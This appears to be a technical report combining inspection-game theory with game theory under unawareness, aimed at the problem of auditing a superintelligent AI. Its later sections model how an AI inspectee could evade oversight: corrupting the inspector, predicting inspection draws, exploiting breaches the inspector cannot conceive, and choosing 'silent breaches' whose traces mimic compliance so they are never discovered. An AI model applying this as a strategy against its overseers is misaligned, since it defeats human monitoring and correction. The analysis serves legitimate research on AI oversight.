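# Inspection under unawareness: auditing an inspectee whose possible violations the inspector cannot conceive

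## Inspection games and the violations they leave out

Inspection under unawareness is the problem of checking that a party keeps an agreement when the inspector has never thought of some of the ways to break it. The problem lies between two branches of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since the 1960s, research on inspection games has produced advice on how often to inspect nuclear plants, tax returns and train passengers. The other branch studies unawareness, which means lacking the concept of an action rather than being unsure whether someone takes it. The two branches have had little contact. Checking that a superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than any human, keeps an agreement would require both, because the AI could think of acts that its human inspectors cannot.

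### The inspection game

An inspection game has two players, an inspector and an inspectee. The inspector checks whether the inspectee keeps to the terms of a treaty, law or contract, which the inspectee has some incentive to break. A breach is any act by the inspectee that violates those terms. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector wants to deter breaches and to detect any that occur as soon and as surely as she can, while an inspectee that has decided to cheat wants to escape detection. The inspector has the resources to check only part of what goes on.

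Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish this situation from two similar ones. In quality control, faults arise by accident. In a search, such as a destroyer's hunt for a submarine, the hiding party breaks no rule. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as a game because the inspectee can conceal violations by manipulating the data the inspector relies on.

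The theory of inspection games grew out of arms control. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection, and in 1962 Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation published what Avenhaus and Krieger consider probably the first genuine inspection game. One intended use was a nuclear test ban. In Dresher's game, the inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods. The inspectee can count the visits and needs only one unwatched period to cheat. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shifted attention to accounting for nuclear material and to measurement errors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects under that treaty, says one aim of its safeguards is to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection".

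Avenhaus explains why inspectors check at random with a complaint from 1997 by the city treasurer of Munich, who found that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. If nobody checks tickets, passengers stop paying. If inspectors check everyone, all passengers pay and the checks waste money, so the operator has reason to cut them back, and fare-dodging returns. No fixed pattern of checking and paying is stable. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, and here that requires both sides to randomise. If f is the fare and b the fine, a passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging when the probability of a check equals f/b. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, that means checking one passenger in twenty. In that equilibrium the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. Avenhaus suggests that they fell short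 in Munich partly because the checks were not purely random and habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked.

### A running example

From here on, this report uses a small two-by-two game with invented payoffs. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves the general form of this game. The inspectee either complies or commits one particular breach, K. The inspector either inspects, which lowers its payoff by 2, or stays away. An inspection always finds K if K has happened and never raises a false alarm. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell.

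| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee commits K |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −2, 0 | −2, −30 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |

Let p be the probability of an inspection. An inspectee that commits K expects −30p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 40p, while compliance brings 0. The inspectee therefore expects to gain from K only when p is below 0.25, the deterrence threshold. Under the definition in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter when the inspectee can expect less from illegal behaviour than from legal behaviour. This requires the inspectee to be able to compare expected payoffs, but not to be honest or afraid.

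The threshold applies to the chance of detection, and visits matter only as a means to it. In Avenhaus's version for arms control, the inspectee gains d from an undetected breach and loses b from a detected one, and complies if the probability of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + d/b). With the numbers above, this bound is 0.75, which is equivalent to a detection threshold of 0.25. If an inspection method found K only half of the time, the inspector would have to visit twice as often, with probability 0.5.

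Now suppose both sides choose at the same time. Let q be the probability of K. Inspecting costs 2 whatever the inspectee does, and not inspecting leads to average damage of 20q, so the inspector is indifferent when q is 0.1. The equilibrium is an inspection rate of 0.25 and a breach rate of 0.1. The inspectee's expected payoff is 0 and the inspector's is −2, of which 0.5 is the average cost of inspecting and 1.5 the average damage from breaches she misses. Each side's equilibrium rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so tripling the penalty from 30 to 90 would cut the inspection rate to 0.1 but leave the breach rate unchanged.

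Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector does better if she announces her inspection probability in advance and binds herself to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In the example, she announces a rate of 0.25 or slightly above. The inspectee then gains nothing from K and complies, so the inspector bears only the average cost of inspecting, and her payoff rises from −2 to about −0.5. At exactly 0.25 the inspectee is indifferent, but von Stengel shows that compliance is still the only reply consistent with equilibrium, since the inspector could otherwise force it by raising her rate slightly.

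The inspector's plan to inspect is hard to make credible, because once she expects compliance, each inspection seems a waste of money. But if the inspectee foresaw that she would skip inspections, it would go back to cheating. Maschler's remedy, according to von Stengel, is a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose odds the inspectee can verify and whose result the inspector must obey.

### The list of breaches

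Each of these results compares compliance only with K. Arms control officials have often complained that game theorists assume a state might cheat even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus answers that the assumption is unavoidable, because proving that compliance is an equilibrium requires examining departures from it. This is a good answer to the officials, but the proof covers only the departures that the analyst has written down.

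The inspector's modelled action space is the set of inspectee actions that appear in her own description of the situation. In the running example, it contains compliance and K. A breach outside this set is an unconceived breach, and the example will later include one called U. If an inspection for K does not also reveal U, then raising the inspection rate from 0.25 to 1 does not affect whether the inspectee gains from U.

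Avenhaus and Krieger model nuclear safeguards at a store of spent reactor fuel in sealed casks. A single fuel element holds about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount from which someone might make a nuclear device. In their model, the operator has to break a seal to take an element, and inspectors check a random sample of seals between yearly stock-takings. If one of 100 casks has a broken seal, a sample of 50 finds it with probability 0.5. But if the operator has found a way around the seals, checking them has no chance of detecting the removal, and the loss goes undetected until the yearly stock-taking, which the model assumes is perfect.

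More elaborate models keep this assumption. Avenhaus and Krieger sort inspection games played over time into 36 classes by the inspector's objective, the treatment of time, the way each side plans and the kinds of statistical error. None of these four criteria concerns whether the inspector knows every form an illegal activity could take. Von Stengel allows many violations with different rewards, but the inspectee still chooses between "legal action" and "violation" in every period, and an inspection in the same period as a violation always finds it.

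Recent work on auditing AI also specifies the violation before the game begins. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), an auditor checks an AI operator for one kind of failure, not properly removing the influence of deleted data from a trained model. In *PROBE* (2026), a trained auditor questions an AI agent while preset verifiers score the agent's conduct.

### Hidden acts, uncertain acts and unconceived acts

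An inspector can be ignorant in several ways, and inspection theory handles most of them well. On the Munich trains, for example, a passenger may ride without a ticket while the inspector is in another carriage. This is a hidden action. The inspector doesn't see it, but she knows that passengers sometimes ride without a ticket, and she can work out how often to check.

Now suppose she has heard rumours of forged passes good enough to fool her, but does not know whether they exist. She is uncertain which actions are possible, but she can still assign a probability to the forgery and decide whether a better scanner is worth buying. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models the same kind of uncertainty with the roles reversed. A firm does not know whether its inspector can audit at all, and learns about this from whether audits occur. Both sides know every possibility and its initial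 probability.

Uncertainty of this sort does the inspector little harm in the running example. Let r be the probability she assigns to the inspectee being able to commit K. If she never inspects, she expects to lose 20r. If she announces an inspection rate of 0.25, she loses 0.5 and K does not happen. Inspecting is therefore better for her whenever r exceeds 0.025, but this requires her to suspect that K is possible.

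Finally, a passenger may have found a sequence of key presses that makes the ticket machine issue a valid ticket without payment. The inspector looks at the ticket, finds it in order and moves on. She is unaware of the trick, meaning that it has never occurred to her that people could trick the machine, so she has not assigned the possibility any probability, even a low one. She cannot test for the trick or threaten a fine for it, and if she checked more passengers, she would only see more valid tickets.

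Being unaware of a violation differs from giving it probability zero, because someone who gives an event probability zero can still name it and bet against it. Grant and Quiggin (2012) show in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* that, on the standard logical accounts of belief and awareness, a player cannot believe that there are propositions of which he is unaware. They argue that a sensible person may still infer from past experience that such propositions exist. An inspector with that general suspicion is better placed than one without it.

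Few papers combine inspection with unawareness. *Tax evasion with a conscience* (Dufwenberg and Nordblom, 2022) includes unawareness in an inspection game alongside guilt and the opinion of third parties, but its conclusions concern moral motives and making tax returns public. *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense* (2020) models an attacker and a defender in computer security who each play the game they perceive, and one of them may not know that her perception is wrong. No published model seems to focus on an inspector who lacks the concept of a particular breach. The versions of the running example that include U therefore combine published parts in a new way.

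### Why a superintelligence makes it worse

When the inspector and the cheat are both human, the inspector's unawareness tends to be partial and temporary, because they have similar minds and education. The inspector can also hire a former cheat, but she has no such remedy against a superintelligence.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) names this situation in *Cognitive uncontainability*. In the weak form of his definition, an agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when the people dealing with it cannot keep all its possible strategies in mind and cannot sharply predict what it can do. A strong chess program is uncontainable in this sense for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might do on the board. The novice can easily contain it off the board, because he knows it will not reach out and knock over the pieces.

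In the strong form, the agent also knows facts that the others do not, and can win by means that they could not have invented and would not understand even if they saw them beforehand. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 11th-century householder who wants a cooler house. The householder would understand bringing in cold water from the river, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, which relies on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that nobody then knew.

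The two forms pose different problems for an inspector. The chess novice knows every legal move but can't see where the moves lead, so more time and computing power might be enough to help. More time with the sketch would not help the 11th-century householder, and an inspector in that position could obtain the inspectee's actual plan and still not see that it was a breach. Some writers use the term more loosely, including Yampolskiy, who treats it as another name for the unpredictability of AI. But an inspector who cannot predict which of two known breaches will happen is only uncertain, and the running example shows how well she can cope with that.

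Two arguments suggest that a superintelligence may be uncontainable in the strong sense. The first is that it would act in domains such as human psychology, which is complicated and poorly understood. Many of the tricks that work on people were a surprise when first discovered. The second argument is that people in the 11th century could not have listed the techniques of the 21st, though their brains were like ours, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present generation were the first with a complete list.

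Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, adds biological reasons to think that humans may lack abilities essential to a full understanding of nature. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should have left humans with little more cognitive ability than their ancestors needed to survive. Wolpert also extrapolates to humans from the billions of other species that have ever lived, all of which lacked those essential abilities. He admits that this extrapolation is crude. It treats humans as a random draw from the set of species, even though science sets them apart. His conclusion also concerns a complete science of physical reality, and a breach of an agreement may not involve anything so exotic. The historical argument is stronger here because it concerns practical techniques.

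Some domains, however, leave no room for surprise. No intelligence can beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, because the human already knows perfect play. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the general point that a smarter agent can be predictable when the domain is simple and closed. Physics also sets limits, and no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Computational hardness may likewise prevent an agent from forging a digital signature, if the forgery needs a calculation that no machine could finish, although in most such cases the hardness is conjectured, not proven.

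A more intelligent player can also lose if its handicap is large enough. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates from chess ratings that the program AlphaZero, at about 3500 points, would fall to about 1500 without its queen and lose reliably to a grandmaster at 2500. This estimate is an extrapolation from the value of a pawn, not a match result. Even if it is right, the handicap only limits what the program can achieve and does not help the grandmaster list what the program might try.

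The argument from closed domains is the best of these for an inspector, since an agreement could in principle confine the inspectee to a few narrow activities. Yudkowsky objects that a machine that plays tic-tac-toe is also a physical object, and a clever enough one might use its own transistors as a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Calling a domain closed means claiming to have thought of every way out of it, which is the same kind of claim as saying that a list of breaches is complete. Limits from physics are more reliable because they rule out a result whatever the method.

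Yudkowsky notes that even a system less able than humans overall can surprise them if it searches among possibilities that humans handle badly. But inspectors can usually understand such a system's trick once they have seen it.

A superintelligent inspectee might also defeat inspection without exploiting a concept the inspector lacks. It might be impossible to punish, so that the −30 in the table would not deter it. It might corrupt the inspector, or predict her random draws and commit K only on days when she stays away. Any of these would make inspection fail in the running example even if K were the only possible violation, and any of them may be a greater danger in practice than unawareness. To isolate unawareness, the rest of the analysis assumes that someone can enforce the penalties, the inspector is honest, and her random choices stay secret until she acts, even when she has announced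 the odds.

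## How a game is written down when the inspector lacks the concept of a breach

Game theorists usually write down a game that unfolds in steps as a tree. Each node is a point at which someone moves, each branch is an action open to that player, and each end point carries the payoffs. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart when she moves form an information set. Standard theory assumes that the analyst and all the players have the same tree in mind. This fails when an inspectee is about to commit a breach that the inspector has never thought of, because only the inspectee's tree includes the breach.

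### Why one tree is not enough

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, illustrate the problem with a two-move game. Player A can go down, which ends the game with a payoff of 1 for each player, or across, which passes the move to B. B can then go across, which gives A 0 and B 2, or down, which gives A 2 and B 3. When both players know the whole tree, it is a Nash equilibrium for A to go across and B to go down.

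Now suppose that A has never thought of B's move down. As far as she can see, going across leads only to a payoff of 0, so she goes down and takes 1. Her reasoning is sound, but Nash equilibrium cannot describe her position. In a Nash equilibrium, she would keep her strategy if she knew B's, but here B's strategy includes a move that she cannot conceive of.

A single game tree cannot represent this well, because A ought to take B's move down into account if the tree includes it, and B loses the move too if the analyst deletes it. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows that deletion also distorts what players can infer from each other. In its example, two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert, and player II would rather hear Mozart than either. In one version, the Mozart concert is in a distant town, and II can get there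 only if player I lends him her car. If she keeps it, he can infer that she hopes for a payoff above the 2 she would have got by lending it, and so is going to Bach. In the other version, the Mozart concert is in town, but II has never heard of it and I does not tell him. He misses Mozart in both versions, but in the second he can infer nothing from her silence, because he does not know there was anything to tell. An inspector is in II's position in the second version when an inspectee's declaration omits something she never thought to ask about.

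John Harsanyi's standard remedy for missing information is to add an opening move by chance, whose result some players do not see. Those players must still know every result that chance could produce. Heifetz and colleagues show that being unaware of a possibility can lead to different behaviour from giving it a probability of zero, so an analyst cannot always represent the inspector's unawareness by keeping the full tree and setting that probability to zero. In their example, a decision maker must choose policy 0 or policy 1. Each policy suits one state of the world, and a mismatch lowers her payoff and her adviser's by 1 each. The adviser sees the state and recommends a policy, and a false recommendation lowers his payoff by a further 10.

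If the decision maker gives state 1 a probability of zero, a recommendation of policy 1 surprises her. But she infers that state 1 holds, because a rational adviser would recommend policy 1 only in that state, and she switches to policy 1. If she is unaware of state 1, she concludes that the adviser has behaved irrationally and stays with policy 0. She might also explain the surprise wrongly, for example by imagining a state in which the adviser's interests oppose hers, and then she would ignore his advice too. A single credible warning would therefore correct an inspector who had given a breach a probability of zero, but an inspector without the concept might dismiss or misread it.

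### The impossibility result

Before economists modeled unawareness in game trees, they tried to represent it with a state space, their usual tool for describing knowledge. A state is a complete description of one way the world might be, and an event is a set of states. In the usual version, a person knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that a standard model of this kind cannot represent a person who is unaware of some things and knows others.

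They place three conditions on unawareness. A person who is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it. She never knows that she is unaware of a specific event, although she may know there is something she is unaware of. If she is unaware of an event, she is unaware of being unaware of it. They combine these conditions with necessitation, a common assumption that people know whatever is true in every state.

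*Unawareness* (Schipper 2014) gives the proof in one line. In words, suppose that an inspector is unaware of some event, and call this fact W. She is also unaware of W, so she does not know that she does not know W. But no one ever knows that she is unaware of a specific event, so the statement "she does not know W" is true in every state. By necessitation she must then know that statement, which is a contradiction. W is therefore impossible, and the inspector is aware of every event.

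An example from Dekel and colleagues shows how this goes wrong in a promising model. A dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at intruding dogs, but one night neither makes a sound. Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson does not make this inference and still considers a human intruder, an intruding dog and no intruder all possible. He does not know that there was a human intruder, does not know that he does not know, and so on at every further level, which looks like unawareness. But this happens only on silent nights, so the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" consists of the same states as the event "nobody came". Because he is aware of that event, in this model he can identify exactly what he is unaware of.

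These models use the same states to represent both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the person's own. This is a problem when an inspector has never thought of a breach. Her states should leave open whether it happened, so that the breach is neither true nor false in them, but the analyst's states have to specify whether it happened.

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, defends the single state space. He argues that anyone with real gaps in awareness violates necessitation, so necessitation cannot count against the model, and he proposes a revised version that allows unawareness. His argument has some force, since it is odd to say that an inspector knows a tautology about a breach she cannot conceive. But Dekel and colleagues prove a second theorem from a weaker assumption, that someone who is aware of a proposition knows obvious truths about it, such as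 that it implies itself. Under this assumption, a person who is unaware of even one proposition is unaware of every proposition and knows nothing.

Most later work no longer uses a single state space. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several, some richer than others. Schipper illustrates them with the sale of a firm whose owner is aware of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation, while the buyer is aware only of the innovation. The analyst's space describes both possibilities, the owner's describes only the lawsuit, and the buyer's describes only the innovation. A fourth space, which describes neither, represents how each party thinks the other sees the situation. In an inspection, too, each side can be unaware of something the other knows, if the inspector has a test that the inspectee has never thought of.

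### A family of trees

The same idea works for games. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, give a recent version of the construction by Heifetz and colleagues. The construction starts with a full tree that contains every physical move. The analyst then adds smaller trees by deleting actions and whatever follows them. Every end point of a smaller tree must also be an end point of the full tree, so that it has payoffs. A player who moves at a node in a smaller tree must also keep at least one action there.

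Next, the analyst links the trees by specifying, for every node of every tree, the information set of the player who moves there. That set may lie in a smaller tree. Suppose a player can go left, middle or right in the full tree, but her information set lies in a tree without the middle branch. She then chooses between left and right. If she chooses left in the smaller tree, she also moves left in the full one.

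Several conditions keep these views coherent. An information set must lie within a single tree, and that tree cannot contain more than the tree in which the player is actually moving. A player expects to keep seeing the game as she does now, even if the next move will change her view. If players forget nothing, their awareness can grow during play but cannot shrink.

The term "strategy" also has a different meaning here. In a standard game, a strategy is a plan for every situation that could arise, which the player can make before the game begins. A player who is unaware of some situations cannot make such a plan, so her strategy is the analyst's list of what she would do in each state of mind she might come to have.

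Halpern and Rêgo instead start from the augmented game, a tree in which each node also carries the set of histories (sequences of moves) that the player moving there is aware of. Their model contains several augmented games, one of which describes what is really going on. A separate rule assigns to each node the augmented game that the player believes is the true one, and her information set within it. They need this rule because an information set in their trees may contain histories that the player has never thought of. In the construction by Heifetz and colleagues, the position of the information set already shows what the player is aware of.

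Feinberg (2020), in *Games with Unawareness*, describes a game as a collection of views: how Alice sees it, how she thinks Bob sees it, how she thinks he thinks she sees it, and so on. In one of his examples, Alice the baker has a contract to deliver to Bob's coffee shop on Monday. Bob notices roadworks that Alice has not foreseen, which give her delivery a 50% chance of failing. If he tells her, she can invoke the contract's clause on unforeseen events and deliver on Tuesday at the full price, and his payoff is −2. If he says nothing, she sets out on Monday and his expected payoff is 0. He therefore keeps quiet, and Alice, unaware of the roadworks, does not notice that he made a choice.

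Foo and Schipper note that, despite these differences, all the approaches model the same kind of awareness. The approaches differ more in what counts as a solution.

### Solving the game

Halpern and Rêgo's generalized Nash equilibrium assigns one strategy to each pair of a player and a game that this player might take to be the true one. Each strategy must be a best response within that game. A player who first believes the game tree is small and later discovers a larger one therefore counts as two players. This is reasonable because she cannot prepare for the larger tree while she believes in the small one.

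They apply the idea to a version of the across/down game in which both players know every move, but A thinks there is a probability x that B is unaware of his move down. In her augmented game, chance moves first and makes B aware or unaware. An unaware B can only go across, and an aware B prefers to go down. Going across therefore gives A an average of 2(1 − x), and going down gives her 1, so she goes across only if x is below one half. If x is above one half, she goes down and both players get 1, although both know the moves that would have given them 2 and 3.

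The game has another generalized Nash equilibrium for every value of x, in which A expects even an aware B to go across. So she goes down, and B never gets the chance to show her she is wrong. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007) excludes such equilibria by generalising sequential equilibrium, which requires a best response at every information set, including those that play never reaches.

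To prove that a generalized Nash equilibrium always exists, Halpern and Rêgo combine all the augmented games into one standard game. Chance first draws one of these games, each with positive probability. Each pair of an original player and a game that player perceives becomes a separate player, who earns a payoff only when chance draws that game. They also remove any move that the player who would make it is unaware of. The Nash equilibria of the combined game correspond one to one with the generalized Nash equilibria of the original. They show that the combined game always has a Nash equilibrium, so the original always has a generalized one.

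This translation is a mathematical device and doesn't describe how players reason. As Heifetz and colleagues point out, players in a standard game understand the whole tree and initially assign positive probability to every chance move. An unaware player is certain of her own tree, and she may switch to another even when nothing that physically happened in the game contradicted the first.

Heifetz and colleagues also doubt that equilibrium suits these games. Equilibrium normally results from learning or agreement, but a player who has just discovered a new action has no experience of it and no agreement about it. Heifetz and colleagues instead use extensive-form rationalizability. Each round of this method keeps only the strategies that are best responses to some belief about what the other players will do, and the next round requires beliefs to fit the remaining strategies. A surprised player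 must explain past moves in the way that assumes the most rationality in the other players. Heifetz and colleagues prove that at least one strategy always survives, but often several do, which makes the prediction less precise.

Schipper shares these doubts but allows that equilibrium may make sense when nobody's awareness changes along the path of play. This is the case when the inspector never finds out about a breach, so it is reasonable to use equilibrium in the running example.

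Feinberg shows more generally that any game with unawareness in which players choose once and simultaneously can be rewritten as a game of incomplete information, the kind that Harsanyi's method produces. The rewritten game preserves every player's view, but its usual equilibria include outcomes that Feinberg's extension of Nash equilibrium excludes. Giving unknown actions a probability of zero can therefore reproduce the structure of such a game but not its solution.

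### The unconceived breach U

In the running example, the unconceived breach U gains the inspectee 10 and does 20 in damage, the same as an undetected K, but the test for K never detects U. As before, the inspector's payoff comes first.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee commits K | Inspectee commits U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −2, 0 | −2, −30 | −22, 10 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −20, 10 | −20, 10 |

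In the full tree, the inspector first announces her inspection rate. The inspectee then complies, commits K or commits U, and a random draw decides whether she inspects. The smaller tree is the same but without U. The inspectee's information set is in the full tree. The inspector's information set is in the smaller tree, which also contains the inspectee she imagines, who can only comply or commit K.

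A generalized Nash equilibrium therefore needs a strategy for the inspector, one for the imagined inspectee and one for the real inspectee. In the smaller tree, the earlier solution still holds. The inspector announces a rate of 0.25, the imagined inspectee complies, and the inspector expects a payoff of −0.5. Her announcement also applies in the full tree, where the real inspectee expects 0 from compliance, 0 from K and 10 from U, so it commits U in every period. The inspector's true payoff is −20.5, from 20 in damage and 0.5 in inspection costs.

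Raising the inspection rate only lowers her true payoff, which is −20 − 2p at a rate of p and −22 if she inspects every time. Tripling the penalty to 90 does not help either, since an inspectee that commits U never incurs it. The answer also does not depend on the solution concept. Rationalizability selects U too, because U is better for the inspectee than compliance at every inspection rate and better than K at every rate above zero.

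Becoming aware of U would help the inspector little if she had no test for it. She could save 0.5 by giving up inspections, but she would still lose 20. Its main benefit would be to let her start looking for a test.

Growing awareness also complicates inspector leadership, which requires the inspector to commit in advance. Rêgo and Halpern observe that, in a standard game, a player can make her threats credible by writing a program to play for her and then leaving. A player whose awareness may grow cannot write a program for the whole game at the start. She has to write a new one when she learns of new moves, and once she can do that, her old threats are no longer credible. Maschler's roulette wheel is such a program, and if the inspector can reopen it to add a test for U, she can also reopen it to save the cost of checking for K.

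### What the inspectee believes about the inspector

So far the inspectee has been certain that the inspector is unaware of U. Suppose instead that it assigns probability w to her being aware, and that an aware inspector would catch U half the time and impose the same penalty of 30. The inspectee then expects to be caught with probability 0.5w, so its expected payoff from U is −30(0.5w) + 10(1 − 0.5w) = 10 − 20w, which is positive only when w is below 0.5.

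This calculation mirrors the across/down game, with the inspectee in the role of A. An inspector who has never thought of U can be protected from it without doing anything, because the inspectee takes her for someone who has. Deterrence requires that w times an aware inspector's detection rate be at least 0.25, the threshold from the original example. If an aware inspector would catch U less than a quarter of the time, no belief about her awareness will deter the inspectee. Tripling the penalty to 90 lowers the threshold to 0.1, so a belief of 0.2 is enough.

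The protection depends on the inspectee being unable to tell aware inspectors from unaware ones, and this may not hold. An aware inspector usually has a reason to reveal what she knows, because if she proves that she has a test for U, w rises to 1 and the inspectee complies. But if aware inspectors generally do this, silence becomes a sign of unawareness. An aware inspector might still stay silent to avoid teaching U to other inspectees, or because the inspectee could work around a test that it knew about. An inspectorate could also keep its tests secret as a general rule, losing some deterrence against breaches it knows about but gaining some against those it does not.

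An inspectee that misjudges the inspector can harm both sides. If it is wrongly certain that she is unaware, it commits U expecting a payoff of 10, but its average payoff is −10. The inspector catches only half of these breaches and suffers average damage of 10, which she would have avoided if the inspectee had known about her test.

Feinberg constructs a game with a similar result. Alice and Bob are both aware of every action, but Alice thinks Bob is unaware of one of hers. The game she thinks Bob sees has an equilibrium that gives each of them 3. She expects him to play his part in it, so she uses the supposedly secret action to try to get 4. Bob knows about the action and knows that she thinks he doesn't, so he prepares for it. Alice ends up with 0 and Bob with 1, although the only equilibrium of the full game gives each of them 2.

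An inspectee that models its inspector well will rarely make such mistakes, which leaves an inspector who really is unaware worse off. Suppose the inspectee starts with w at 0.6, which is enough to deter it, and then receives a clue about the inspector's awareness that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the clue points to unawareness, w falls to about 0.27 and the inspectee commits U. This happens to an unaware inspector four times out of five. When clues are equally reliable in both directions, the protection fails as soon as their reliability exceeds the inspectee's initial w. A superintelligence could gather such clues from the inspector's publications, equipment and questions.

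If a breach relies on facts that no human has discovered, as in the strong form of Yudkowsky's cognitive uncontainability, the inspectee has reason to put w, the probability that the inspector is aware of the breach, close to zero without knowing anything about this inspector. The inspectee can also choose among the breaches it has found. Suppose it knows ten, and thinks the inspector is aware of each of the first nine with probability 0.9 but of the tenth with probability only 0.1. With the same detection rate of one half, each of the first nine has an expected payoff of −8, and the tenth has an expected payoff of 8. This inspectee is deterred only if it thinks the inspector is probably aware of each breach it knows.

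## Why an unconceived breach can go unnoticed for good

So far the running example has covered a single period and left out what the inspector sees when it ends. U does 20 in damage, which she may notice and trace back to U. She would then include U in her model of the game in the next period. Whether she learns of a breach therefore depends partly on which one the inspectee picks, and a patient inspectee has reason to pick one whose effects won't lead her to discover it.

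### Games that change when people play them

Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, argues that the usual case for equilibrium, that players learn their way to it by meeting the same situation repeatedly, often fails under unawareness. While learning rules out possibilities, discovery adds one the player had not conceived of, so she no longer faces the same game. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying", because rational play destroys some player's view of them.

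In his simplest example, player 1 can do a job herself or delegate it to player 2, who then has three possible actions. She is aware of only two of them, and either would leave her better off than doing the job herself, so she delegates. Player 2 takes the third action because it is the best one for him, and he gets 10 while she gets 0. She learns of this action from the result. Next time she expects him to take it again, so she does the job herself.

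Every solution concept that game theorists had proposed for games with unawareness, including generalized Nash equilibrium, selects delegation followed by the unforeseen action. Schipper argues that this is not an equilibrium in the usual sense, because rational players would not play this way twice.

The second time, player 1 faces the discovered version of the original game. It has the same players, trees and payoffs, and only the information sets differ. Each player now starts in the tree that contains everything she was aware of by the end of the previous round. A discovery process specifies how the players act in every version of the game, and therefore which version comes next. Only the analyst sees the whole process, because a player who saw it would have nothing left to discover.

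A self-confirming game is a version of the game in which play reveals nothing new to anyone, so the discovery process stops there. Awareness never shrinks, so the process cannot return to a version it has left. Because the number of versions is finite, every discovery process eventually reaches a self-confirming game.

Once players' awareness stops changing, their behaviour can become stable too. In a self-confirming equilibrium, no player's awareness changes during play, each player acts optimally given her beliefs, and nothing she observes contradicts those beliefs. This concept is weaker than Nash equilibrium because a player can hold false beliefs for ever about moves that nobody makes.

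Schipper's main theorem is that rational play can lead from any finite game with unawareness to a self-confirming game that has a self-confirming equilibrium. Play is rational if players choose rationalizable strategies in every version of the game. Schipper also assumes that the same players meet in every round, see their own payoffs at the end of it, and care only about the current round. He adds the last assumption so that nobody tries to teach or mislead the others to benefit in later rounds.

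The theorem does not guarantee that every player becomes fully aware. In a richer version of the delegation example, player 1 has an action that player 2 has never thought of. She can use it only after he makes a particular move, and he never makes that move because another looks better to him. Both would gain if he knew about the action, but she has no way to tell him within the game. Schipper suspects that most real situations contain lasting gaps in awareness like this one.

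### Loud and silent breaches

Schipper does not discuss inspection, so the application and numbers that follow are new. An inspector's model leads her to expect certain traces from compliance and others from K. She has to revise the model if a breach leaves a trace that fits neither, but she has no reason to revise it if the breach's traces look like those of compliance.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates both cases. In the first, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, the locals breed cobras to collect it, many escape, and the number of snakes goes up. The governor's model cannot explain the increase, so he has to abandon it. In the second, an imaginary tribe prays before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. Every sunrise fits their belief, and they will never risk skipping a day, which is the only experiment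 that would refute it.

An inspector with an incomplete list of breaches is like the tribe, except that she does not know which experiment would help. The governor is luckier than most inspectors would be, because Halpern and colleagues assume in the formal version of his story that he adopts the correct model as soon as the old one fails.

Suppose the inspectee can choose between two unconceived breaches. One, U, gains it 10 once, because the damage leads the inspector to U and she closes it off. The other, a silent breach, gains it 2 per period and leaves the same traces as compliance. If the inspectee values a gain in the next period at 0.9 times the same gain now, the silent breach is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, twice as much as U. If its damage is in the same proportion to its gain as U's, the inspector loses 4 per period, or 40 in total with the same discounting, compared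 with 20 from a single U.

The inspector announces her rate of 0.25, finds no K and sees what she expected. Her awareness therefore does not change, and her inspection rate is optimal given her beliefs. The process is at rest from the first period, so she never learns of the silent breach.

This result departs from two of Schipper's assumptions, one of which is that players see their full payoffs after each period. If the inspector saw hers, she would notice a loss of 4, which no outcome in her model can produce. The breach goes unnoticed only if she does not measure the damage or if it appears much later. Schipper mentions Röntgen, who discovered X-rays without realising at first that they were harmful. Discovery processes still come to rest without this assumption, because there are only finitely many versions and awareness never shrinks.

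The other departure is the inspectee's patience. An inspectee that cared only about the current period would start with U, because 10 is more than 2. Once the inspector discovered and closed U, the silent breach would be the best option left. The process would stop there, with the inspector aware of U but not of the silent breach.

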